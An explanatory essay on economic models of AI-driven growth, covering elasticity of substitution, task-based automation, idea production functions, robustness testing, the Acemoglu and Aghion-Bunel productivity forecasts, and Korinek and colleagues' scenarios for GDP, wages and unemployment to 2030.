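# How robust are economic models of AI-driven growth? Parameter values and structural assumptions

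## What an AI growth model contains and what makes its results robust

A growth model is a small set of equations linking an economy's output to the machines, workers and knowledge that produce it. Economists use such models to study how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect output, productivity and wages, and their results differ greatly. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys a range of models, including some in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

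Forecasts about the technology explain only part of this gap. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) also attributes it to different assumptions about which tasks AI covers, how much tasks depend on one another, how quickly firms adopt AI and reorganise around it, and whether innovation responds to AI. Some of these assumptions are parameter values, and others concern the form of the equations.

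### Output, income shares and productivity

The production function is the equation that turns inputs into output. In its simplest form it is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. They also usually assume competitive markets, in which each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. The labour share is total wages divided by output, and the capital share is the rest. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calibrates today's labour share to about 60 percent.

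Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour do not explain. To find it, economists weight the growth of each input by its share of income and subtract the sum from the growth of output. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, with income shares of 40 percent for capital and 60 percent for labour. The inputs account for 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 points of output growth, and TFP growth is the remaining 1.2 points. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is a TFP figure, so it leaves out any output from extra machines that firms install in response to AI.

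Unlike labour, capital can be made from the economy's own output. If people save a fraction s of output Y, and a fraction δ of the capital stock K wears out each year, next year's stock is K + sY − δK. More capital yields more output, which allows more saving and so more capital. Whether this loop can sustain growth by itself depends on how much output another machine adds when the number of workers stays the same.

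### Substitution between inputs

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to the other, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 (left and right shoes are the extreme case, with σ = 0) and substitutes if σ is above 1.

The CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", has the same σ at every mix of inputs. For two equally weighted inputs X₁ and X₂ it reads

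Y = [½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 1, the exponent ρ is zero and the formula cannot be evaluated directly. Its limit as σ approaches 1 is the Cobb–Douglas function, which in this case is the square root of X₁X₂.

With one unit of each input, output is 1. If X₁ rises tenfold while X₂ stays fixed, then at σ = 0.5, where the exponent ρ is −1, output rises to Y = 1/(½ × 1/10 + ½) ≈ 1.8. The following table shows output for other values of σ when X₁ is multiplied by 10 and by 1,000.

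| σ | Output at X₁ = 10 | Output at X₁ = 1,000 | Ceiling as X₁ grows without limit | Income share of X₁ at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 | 32% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none | 50% |
| 1.1 | 3.4 | 54 | none | 65% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none | 97% |

In the top row, a thousandfold increase in one input barely doubles output because the other input has become a bottleneck, or weak link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the real example of desktop computers, which have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, though the people using them are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. The last column shows the same effect in prices. When σ is below 1, the plentiful input becomes so cheap that its owners' share of income collapses, and nearly all spending goes to the scarce input.

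The table also shows that changing a parameter can switch a model from one regime to another. At X₁ = 1,000, output rises smoothly by a factor of about three as σ increases from 0.9 to 1.1. However, output has a ceiling of 512 at σ = 0.9 and no ceiling at σ = 1.1.

Suppose X₁ is capital and X₂ is a fixed workforce. Below σ = 1, output per machine falls towards zero as machines multiply, so saving eventually cannot keep the capital stock growing. Above σ = 1, output per machine never falls below (½)^(σ/(σ−1)), which is a quarter of a unit at σ = 2. That floor may still be too low to sustain growth, because saving first has to replace worn-out machines. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that capital accumulation alone cannot sustain growth when σ is at or below 1, and that the threshold may lie well above 1, depending on the other parameters. If people save a quarter of output and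 5 percent of machines wear out each year, each machine in the example must yield at least 0.2 units a year, which requires σ above roughly 1.76.

Steady growth in labour productivity changes the growth rates, but long-run growth still depends on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above or below 1. Leaving depreciation aside, Trammell and Korinek compare the growth rate that saving could finance if capital were the only input with the growth rate of labour productivity. Long-run growth equals the lower rate when capital and labour are complements (σ < 1) and the higher rate when they are substitutes (σ > 1). If the capital rate is 10 percent and the labour rate is 2 percent, raising σ from below 1 to above 1 increases long-run growth from 2 percent to 10 percent.

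### Tasks

Much of the AI literature replaces the two broad inputs with a task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each performed by either labour or capital. Automation moves tasks from labour to capital. The automated share, f, is the fraction of a sector's tasks that machines do (f_Y for the production of goods, f_A for research in general). Economists combine the tasks with a CES formula, where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, not how easily capital can replace labour within a task. In Korinek and colleagues' model, for example, capital and labour are perfect substitutes within a task, while σ across tasks is 0.5.

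If all tasks carry equal weight, capital spreads evenly over the automated ones and labour over the others. Each automated task gets K/f units of capital and each remaining task L/(1 − f) units of labour, so that

Y = [f(K/f)^ρ + (1 − f)(L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

This holds as long as each automated task gets at least as much capital as each remaining task gets labour. With less capital than that, firms leave some automatable tasks to people. The two-input example is this model with f = ½, apart from a change of units.

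With σ = 0.5, output approaches a ceiling of L/(1 − f)² as capital grows without limit. The ceiling is 4L when machines do half the tasks, 16L when they do three quarters, and 100L when they do nine tenths. At f = 1 there is no ceiling, because no task needs a person and output is proportional to capital.

The formula implies that when σ is below 1, automation works like a technology that makes *workers* more productive, as Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones observed. Workers concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each, while capital is spread over more tasks. Wages can therefore rise during partial automation even though machines are taking over work.

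### Ideas

None of this explains where productivity growth comes from. An exogenous growth model takes it as given, say 2 percent a year. Other models add an idea production function, which relates new knowledge to research effort and to the knowledge that already exists. A common version gives the growth rate of knowledge as

g = θ × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is the stock of knowledge, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research scales as more people work at once, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. When β is positive, each proportional improvement in A takes more effort than the last.

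Economists call a model with positive β semi-endogenous. In such a model, a constant number of researchers produces ever slower growth, and steady growth requires research effort to keep rising. In the long run, knowledge grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's review cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one third for the economy as a whole. At that ratio, increasing research effort by 3 percent every year produces 1 percent annual growth in knowledge. A one-off doubling of effort eventually leaves the stock of knowledge 26 percent higher (2 to the power of one third) than it would have been, but does not change the long-run growth rate.

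At β = 0, a fixed number of researchers sustains growth forever, and the model is fully endogenous. When β is below zero, knowledge makes further discovery so much easier that growth speeds up even with a fixed number of researchers. AI enters the function when machines can do research, because research effort can then grow with the capital stock instead of the population.

### Two meanings of explosive growth

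Writers use "explosive growth" to mean either very fast growth or growth whose rate keeps rising. In the first sense, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) takes the term to mean growth about ten times faster than today's, and reports that the researcher Tom Davidson defines it as growth in gross world product above 30 percent a year. When the growth rate keeps rising, output may still be finite at every date, or it may become infinite at a finite date, which is called a singularity.

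In a singularity, technology grows to infinity in a finite time. Suppose the growth rate of technology is proportional to its level, and the first doubling takes a year. The growth rate has then doubled, so the second doubling takes half a year, the third takes a quarter, and infinitely many doublings take two years in total. Physical limits would prevent this, so the result is best understood as growth that keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

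Either kind of explosion can occur without the other. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy with fully automated production that still needs land, which is in fixed supply and has a Cobb–Douglas share of 5 percent. Long-run output growth equals productivity growth divided by land's share, so productivity growth of 2 percent a year produces constant output growth of 40 percent a year, well over Davidson's 30 percent threshold. If growth instead starts at 2 percent a year and rises by 0.01 percentage points each year, it accelerates forever but takes 2,800 years to reach 30 percent.

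### Parameters and structural assumptions

A parameter is a number inside a model's equations, such as σ, β or the automated share f. A structural assumption is a choice about the equations themselves, such as which variables they include, how inputs combine, and which variables feed back on others. For example, a model that sets the parameter σ to 0.5 makes a structural assumption if it uses the same σ for every pair of tasks and at every date. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that σ may vary in reality with the mix of inputs and over time.

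Some results follow from a model's structure alone. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that in a Cobb–Douglas function of capital and labour, better technology cannot change the shares of income going to each, because the exponents fix them. If an economist uses that function with fixed exponents and finds that AI leaves the labour share unchanged, the finding restates an assumption. Structure can also rule out a result. Korinek and colleagues say that their model cannot generate a singularity because it omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so changing its parameters would not produce one.

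However, a difference in structure becomes a difference in parameter values when a larger model contains both structures as special cases. For example, Cobb–Douglas production and perfect substitution are both cases of the CES function, with an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1 and σ = ∞ respectively. Semi-endogenous and fully endogenous growth differ in whether β is zero. Similarly, whether the economy needs land becomes a question about the size of the land share.

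The same thing happened in ecology. Several models of predators and prey implied that killing a constant proportion of both species favours the prey, a result known as the Volterra principle, and philosophers took the agreement as a prime example of robustness. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) sets up one model that leaves the functions for prey growth and predation unspecified, and proves the principle for the whole family. It argues that the models, which had seemed independent, are therefore versions of one general model.

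A structural assumption can be estimated if it is expressed as a parameter, but the choice of value can still change the kind of growth a model predicts. With fully automated production and steadily improving technology, a land share of 5 percent gives fast but constant growth, while a share of exactly zero gives growth that accelerates without end. Trammell and Korinek call the difference a technicality when the land share is small. That seems fair for the growth rate over the next few decades, but a claim about singularities depends on whether the share is exactly zero.

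### Ways of testing a result

A result is robust if it stays the same when a stated set of parameters or assumptions changes. Calling a result robust tells readers little unless that set is specified. Philosophers of science generally follow *The Robust Volterra Principle*, a 2008 paper by Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman, in distinguishing robustness to changes in a model's parameters, its structure, and the way it represents the system (for example, with equations for a whole population or with a simulation of individuals).

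The simplest test changes one parameter at a time and holds the others fixed. Its results are easy to interpret, but it can make a conclusion look robust when changing several parameters together would overturn it. In the earlier two-input economy, with σ = 1.5, a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, capital cannot sustain growth by itself. This remains true if only σ rises to 1.7 or only the saving rate rises to 35 percent. If both rise, the economy grows at about 1.5 percent a year indefinitely.

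Scenarios change several parameters at once. Korinek and colleagues vary the share of tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, the gain per task, and the split between replacing and assisting workers, and they attach no probabilities to the results. Comparing scenarios shows how far apart the outcomes can be, but not which parameter accounts for most of the difference.

Monte Carlo analysis goes further by giving every uncertain parameter a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for each parameter, solves the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The modeller can then report, for example, the proportion of draws in which growth passes 30 percent. That proportion is only as reliable as the distributions. If σ is drawn only from values between 0.3 and 0.9, capital-driven growth will never appear in the two-input economy, however many draws the computer makes.

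All of these methods leave the equations unchanged. To test the equations, a modeller can replace one functional form with another, add a missing input such as land, or cut a feedback loop. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, distinguish assumptions meant to describe real causes from those that only make the mathematics solvable. If removing an assumption of the second kind also removes the conclusion, the conclusion was probably an artefact. Houkes and colleagues also argue that such failures are useful because they show which assumption was producing the result.

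Comparing separate models is the broadest test and the hardest to interpret. The models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which assumption causes a disagreement. When the models agree, the agreement may come from an assumption they all share, a problem the philosopher William Wimsatt called "illusory robustness".

### Sign, size, timing and regime

Whether a result is robust also depends on what kind of conclusion it is. It may concern the *sign* of an effect (do wages rise or fall?), its *size*, its *timing*, or the *regime* the economy ends up in: stagnation, steady growth, acceleration or a singularity. A change to a model can overturn one of these conclusions and leave another intact. In the two-input example, raising σ from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the regime because it removes the ceiling on output. The effect on output stays positive, and its size changes little, since a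 tenfold increase in one input multiplies output by 3.4 instead of 2.9.

In models of a fully automated economy, whether wages rise or fall can depend on whether production uses land. Trammell and Korinek find that when production uses only capital and labour, and machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people (any finite σ above 1), wages rise as machines multiply, because more capital makes each worker slightly more valuable. When production also uses land, workers and machines compete for a fixed resource. If all technical progress goes into capital, wages then rise only when σ is below the reciprocal of the land share (20 for a land share of 5 percent), and fall when σ is above it. Output grows rapidly and the labour share falls towards zero in both versions, so those two conclusions don't depend on whether the model includes land.

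A model's prediction of when growth will accelerate can be fragile even when its prediction of the eventual growth regime is robust. According to Princeton (2026), a summary of a talk on work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI may deliver explosive growth but with a delay of 75 years, because human tasks improve slowly and hold back the rest. The eventual regime is compatible with much more dramatic forecasts, but for anyone planning for the 2030s, the result is close to a forecast of ordinary growth.

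## Two forecasts from one formula: Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

In 2024, two forecasts of AI's effect on productivity used the same equation but differed by a factor of about ten. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, MIT economist Daron Acemoglu put the gain in TFP over ten years at 0.66 percent. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put it at 6.8 percent, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The whole difference comes from the parameters. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison last updated in November 2026, shows the two sets of inputs side by side and lets readers try their own.

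### From Hulten's theorem to the formula

The equation rests on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose an economy consists of many tasks, and the productivity of task i, written zᵢ, rises slightly. If the economy is efficient, then

growth of TFP = sum over all tasks of (wᵢ × growth of zᵢ),

where wᵢ is spending on task i divided by GDP. If a task costs 2 percent of GDP and people learn to do it with 1 percent fewer resources, TFP rises by 0.02 percent. No other fact about the task matters. Workers and machines in an efficient economy are already where they add the most, so moving them after a small improvement gains almost nothing extra.

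To turn this into a forecast, Acemoglu gives every task that AI affects the same average cost saving. The sum then reduces to two terms:

TFP gain = GDP share of affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks.

Each term is itself a product. AI can speed up some fraction of all tasks, which economists call the exposed tasks, but firms will use it only for those where it costs less than it saves. The average saving has two parts because the available studies measure labour time, and labour is only part of what a task costs. If wages are 53.5 percent of the cost and AI cuts them by 27 percent, the total cost falls by 14.4 percent. The full formula is therefore

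TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour cost saving × labour share.

With Acemoglu's inputs, AI affects 20% × 23% = 4.6 percent of tasks and saves 14.4 percent of their cost, which gives 0.66 percent.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap | Acemoglu's forecast if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% | 2.0% |
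| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% | |

The last column changes one input at a time, and no single change takes Acemoglu's forecast above 2 percent. The four increases add up to about 2.5 points, well short of the 6.2 points that separate the forecasts, because the inputs multiply each other. Taking logarithms turns the product of the four ratios into a sum, so each input can be assigned a share of the gap. Exposure and profitability together account for 80 percent of the gap. The economists therefore disagree much more about how much of the economy AI will reach than about how useful it is where it is used.

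The labour share hardly differs between the two forecasts. Aghion and Bunel took 57 percent from an earlier draft of Acemoglu's paper, which forecast a gain of 0.71 percent, and Acemoglu later lowered the share.

### How much of the economy AI reaches

Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a large language model could greatly speed up each task in O*NET, a US database of occupations. In a similar task-by-task study, Paweł Gmyrek and colleagues found that 18.5 percent of tasks in advanced countries were exposed to AI. Aghion and Bunel instead chose a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who scored the abilities each job requires and estimated exposure at about 60 percent in the United States and 68 percent in the United Kingdom. That study does not weight tasks by their share of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume that doing so would make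 little difference.

Later OECD work suggests that 20 percent is too low even by Eloundou's method. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same task ratings and finds that AI can speed up 50 to 80 percent of tasks in finance, software and professional services, and 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. The low end of each range assumes a language model alone, and the high end adds software built around it. Both ends assume the language models of 2023, so they exclude later improvements.

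The profitability figure has the weakest support. Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision (software that interprets images) and found that at current costs US firms would gain from using it in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object that a ten-year forecast built on this number assumes AI gets no cheaper for a decade, and that vision may be a poor guide to generative AI. Svanberg and colleagues had also modelled falling costs. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, roughly the recent decline in the price of computing, AI becomes profitable in about half of the exposed tasks within ten years. At 50 percent a year, the share is about 80 percent.

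The objection about falling costs seems right, but a profitable technology can still spread slowly. Filippucci and colleagues forecast adoption instead of relying on profitability, and count only firms that use AI regularly in their core business. They expect 30 percent of US firms to use AI this way by 2034 if it spreads like electricity, and about 60 percent if it spreads like mobile phones. The range for France, Italy and Japan is 15 to 50 percent. Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent is within the US range, while Acemoglu's 23 percent is below it.

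### How much AI saves

Both forecasts base their labour saving on a few early experiments. Acemoglu averages a 14 percent gain among customer service agents and a 40 percent gain in professional writing to get 27 percent. He leaves out a study in which programmers became 55.8 percent faster because he considers its task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel include that study. They also raise the customer service figure to 25 percent, because the agents' gains grew after the first month. The average across the three studies is then 40 percent.

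Filippucci and colleagues use 30 percent, the average of the three most precisely estimated effects, but they do not multiply it by the labour share. They argue that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer, so the saving applies to the whole cost of the task. Dropping the labour share from Acemoglu's formula would raise his forecast from 0.66 to 1.24 percent, a larger change than switching to Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent would make.

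*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a newer experiment, found much larger gains. It gave consulting, data analysis and management tasks to more than 500 professionals and tested 13 models. Professionals with AI earned 81 percent more base pay per minute than those without, and each year of model progress cut the time per task by a further 8 percent. Extending this trend to the middle of the coming decade gives an average productivity gain of 175 percent. With that figure, Acemoglu's formula gives a TFP gain of 19.9 percent over ten years, about 30 times his own forecast. The new productivity figure multiplies the result by 6.5, and most of the remaining difference comes from assuming that AI is profitable in every exposed task. If it were profitable in only 23 percent of them, as Acemoglu assumes, the gain would be 4.6 percent.

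The trend is also less certain than the starting level. For tasks that needed several steps and outside actions, the time fell by only about 5 percent a year, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 11 percent for the other tasks. However, the models in the experiment had no access to tools. All the tasks took between 20 and 60 minutes.

In principle, usage data could replace these experiments. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic's Economic Index applies the same accounting framework to records of how people use the company's Claude models, and estimates 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Even the bottom of that range is slightly above Aghion and Bunel's forecast.

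Aghion and Bunel also report a range of forecasts, from 0.07 points a year when every input takes the lowest value they consider plausible to 1.24 when every input takes the highest. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but it comes from one preferred set of inputs, two of which are at or near the top of their plausible ranges. If each input were equally likely to fall anywhere in its plausible range, independently of the others, the average forecast would be about 0.43 points.

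Multiplying estimates from unrelated studies also creates a problem. The formula uses the average saving across all the tasks AI affects, but the experiments measured savings in work that suited AI well, such as customer chat and short pieces of writing. A broad definition of exposure includes many tasks where AI helps less, so combining 60 percent exposure with a 40 percent saving probably overstates the gain.

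### What no choice of inputs can produce

All four factors are fractions of a whole, so none can exceed 1. If AI could do every task profitably and with no labour cost, the first three factors would equal 1, and the gain would equal the labour share, which Aghion and Bunel put at 57 percent. Spread over ten years, that is about 4.6 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, would make output nearly 14 times larger over the same period.

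The exact ceiling is somewhat higher, because the formula treats a fall in costs as an equal rise in productivity. An economy that needs only 43 percent of its former inputs can produce 2.3 times as much with the inputs it has, or 8.8 percent more each year over a decade. That rate is still far below the threshold, and reaching it requires AI to take over all work within the decade.

The ceiling holds only if the third factor is a true cost saving, but economists often enter a productivity gain instead. A worker who becomes 27 percent more productive needs 21 percent less time for the same work. Those two figures are close, but a productivity gain of 175 percent corresponds to a time saving of only 64 percent, and productivity gains have no upper limit. Using the time saving lowers the forecast in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* from 19.9 to 7.2 percent. The similar first-order formula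 behind Korinek and colleagues' 2026 scenarios also uses productivity gains, so it has no ceiling either.

Whichever measure is used, the formula produces a single rise in the level of output. Aghion and Bunel call the effect transitory because growth is faster while firms adopt AI and returns to its earlier rate once they have all done so. The formula has no idea production function, so higher productivity never speeds up research. It also has no equation for saving, so extra output doesn't fund more machines. The set of affected tasks is fixed at the start, which excludes both new kinds of work and further automation. Entering different numbers into the MIT Stone Center's calculator changes the size of the gain, but no values make growth accelerate, because the growth regime is a structural assumption.

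### Large savings and complementary tasks

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, because it weights each task by what people spent on it before the change. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with the electricity industry, each with sales of about 4 percent of US GDP. The theorem implies that equal productivity losses in the two would do equal damage. But a large loss in electricity would do more damage, because shoppers can go to other stores while an economy short of electricity has no such alternative.

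The theorem does not account for any change in the weights as tasks become cheaper. When σ is below 1, a task that becomes cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, so each further improvement in it has less effect. When σ is above 1, the task's share grows and further improvements have more effect. At σ = 1 the shares stay constant, so the theorem holds for changes of any size.

Baqaee and Farhi derive the next term of the approximation. For a group of tasks with weight w, in an economy where workers can move freely between tasks, it adds

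½ × w(1 − w) × (σ − 1) × (growth of z)²

to the growth of TFP, with both growth rates in logarithms. If nobody can move, (1 − 1/σ) replaces (σ − 1). At σ = 0.5 the two expressions are −0.5 and −1, so locking workers into their old tasks doubles the loss. Because the growth of z enters as a square, the correction is tiny for small savings and large for big ones.

The exact answer is also easy to compute for this simple economy. The table below shows three forecasts recalculated from the productivity gain each assumes, with labour in the affected tasks as one input and everything else as another.

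| Assumption | Acemoglu (27% gain) | Aghion and Bunel (40%) | *Scaling Laws* (175%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, workers stay in their old tasks | 0.53% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| σ = 0.5, workers move freely | 0.56% | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| σ = 1 | 0.59% | 5.9% | 12.2% |
| σ = 2, workers move freely | 0.66% | 6.8% | 19.9% |

The bottom row matches the published forecasts. Entering a productivity gain where the formula uses a cost saving amounts to assuming σ = 2, which makes tasks fairly good substitutes. The choice of σ hardly affects Acemoglu's forecast, which varies by about an eighth of a percentage point across the whole column. Aghion and Bunel's forecast is roughly ten times Acemoglu's at any σ from 0.5 to 2. The third forecast is much more sensitive, and σ can change it by a factor of 2.5 because its gain is so large.

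Historical data suggest that σ is below 1 between industries. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that complementarity took 20 percentage points off total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014, as spending shifted towards industries that improved slowly, a shift known as Baumol's cost disease. Within an industry, however, firms' products are mostly substitutes, so the correction can have the opposite sign if AI helps some firms more than their competitors.

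### Adding sectors to the formula

*Miracle or Myth?*, by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), includes these corrections in the forecast. It keeps Acemoglu's method for the gain within each industry, then combines the industries in a model of the whole economy. The total is the sum of three effects. Productivity rises in the industries that use AI, and other industries gain by buying cheaper inputs from them. The third effect, Baumol's, is negative because industries that AI barely helps come to make up more of GDP.

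Their main scenarios add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, depending mainly on AI adoption and the range of tasks AI can help with. A later version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 US industries and estimates gains of up to 0.9 points. It finds that the loss from the Baumol effect stays small if either consumers readily switch between industries' products or workers and capital can move freely between industries.

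*AI meets trade* (2026), also from the OECD, adds international trade, which lets countries that are slow to adopt AI buy cheaper goods from faster adopters. In its central scenario, AI raises growth in real income per head by 0.1 to 0.95 points a year, depending on the country. All of these results fall within the range of 0.07 to 1.24 points that Aghion and Bunel obtained by varying the inputs to the simple formula. For forecasts of about this size, adding industries, supply chains and trade has therefore mattered less than the choice of inputs. However, none of these additions allows for AI speeding up research, so the agreement is not evidence of how much that omission matters.

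### Is the structure good enough for ten years?

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, points out that Acemoglu's theory has four channels. His forecast draws on two of them, in which AI takes over some tasks and makes workers better at others. He knowingly leaves out the other two, which are new tasks and better machines for tasks that are already automated. He expects little from better machines because generative AI mostly affects different work from earlier automation, and he warns that some new tasks, such as manipulating people online, may do harm. He also doubts that AI-driven breakthroughs in science would show up in output within ten years.

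His other arguments concern what AI can do. In Fortune (2024), he accepted that doctors could use AI for diagnosis, but said this would need far more reliable models. In the draft of his paper, he also argued that the early experiments covered work that is easy to learn, while many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. When he allowed for this, the draft's forecast fell from 0.71 to less than 0.55 percent.

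These arguments support using the small inputs and the simple structure together. If AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks and cuts their cost by 14 percent, second-order terms are negligible and any boost to research is probably small. A much more capable AI would raise the inputs and make the feedback that the equation omits more important. This problem affects Aghion and Bunel's forecast more than Acemoglu's, because they use higher inputs in the same equation.

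Evidence on AI's capability has moved against Acemoglu since he wrote, though evidence on how people use AI is mixed. In the *Scaling Laws* experiment, experts graded work from 0 to 7. People working alone averaged 3.5, and the best models scored above 6 without human help. But people using AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, because those with the strongest models made the models' output worse. This favours Acemoglu's caution about the next few years, as long as firms keep people in charge of the final product. It is weaker evidence about a decade, because firms can reorganise the work in that time.

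Some economists find Acemoglu's estimate too low. His draft estimate was 0.71 percent over the whole decade, but in a blog post on *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Tyler Cowen wrote that 0.71 percentage points a year would be plausible. Aghion and Bunel support their own figure with history. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the US computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. This check uses none of the formula's inputs, but it assumes that AI is comparable to those technologies, which is much of what the forecast is meant to determine.

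Aghion and Bunel also give reasons their forecast could be too high or too low. A few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs, and could limit growth by keeping out the new firms that would spread its benefits. Growth could also exceed the forecast, because AI may help produce ideas as well as goods. Aghion and Bunel expect this to raise the growth rate permanently, but they consider the effect too hard to quantify and leave it out of their estimate.

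## Scenarios for 2030: which results change in size and which change sign

The formula behind the forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel has no equations for saving, job search or research. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues added a simple version of each in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Their model uses assumptions about AI to project GDP, wages and unemployment up to 2030. GDP rises in every run they report, but the average wage can rise or fall depending on how easily the economy can add capital.

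### How the model works

Output is a CES combination of *task instances*. For example, reviewing contracts is a task, and each review is an instance. AI spreads one instance at a time, so some contracts get an AI review while others still get a human one. The model's σ of 0.5 applies to any two instances, even two instances of the same task. This is a strong assumption because it makes AI and human reviews of similar contracts complements, when they look like substitutes. The value of 0.5 traces back to an estimate across three broad occupation groups, which are much coarser units than task instances.

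AI either assists a worker with an instance or replaces the worker with capital, and it cuts the cost by the same percentage either way. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62.4 percent of workers, and AI affects only these jobs. All other workers, from electricians to cleaners, form a second group.

In the main runs, the elasticity of capital supply, ε, is 3, which means the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. Displaced cognitive workers look for new jobs mostly outside cognitive work, where their search is much less effective. Cognitive wages fall only gradually towards the level at which everyone would have work. Research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI speeds up discovery only by making the economy larger.

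### The three scenarios

The table compares the scenarios' inputs and results for the start of 2030. Percentage gains are relative to a path without AI, on which GDP grows by 2 percent a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
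| Productivity gain per instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search in the other group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of unfilled demand for workers advertised each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
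| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, the first-order formula gives a TFP gain of about 3 percent. GDP rises by much more because higher returns also draw in 14 percent more capital. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches about half of Davidson's 30 percent threshold, but total labour income ends up only 0.5 percent above its no-AI path, compared with 81 percent for capital income. Cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31 percent, and a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up the loss.

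Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, reports that some economists who reviewed the draft considered the extreme case a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated what the data already show.

### Capital supply and the average wage

Korinek and colleagues reran two of the scenarios with other values of ε and left every other input unchanged.

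| Scenario | ε | GDP | Average wage | Net return to capital | Capital stock | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | 7.6% | +9.3% | 55.1% |
| | 3 | +8.3% | +2.1% | 7.0% | +13.8% | 56.1% |
| | 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | 6.8% | +15.7% | 56.5% |
| | ∞ | +10.0% | +5.6% | 6.5% | +18.2% | 57.0% |
| Extreme | 1 | +21.3% | −9.2% | 10.3% | +33.5% | 41.2% |
| | 3 | +32.4% | +9.7% | 8.3% | +56.3% | 45.2% |
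| | 6 | +37.2% | +18.3% | 7.5% | +67.1% | 46.9% |
| | ∞ | +43.3% | +30.1% | 6.5% | +82.2% | 49.1% |

GDP rises and the labour share falls in all eight runs. In the extreme scenario, raising ε from its lowest to its highest value doubles the GDP gain and moves the average wage from 9 percent below its no-AI path to 30 percent above it.

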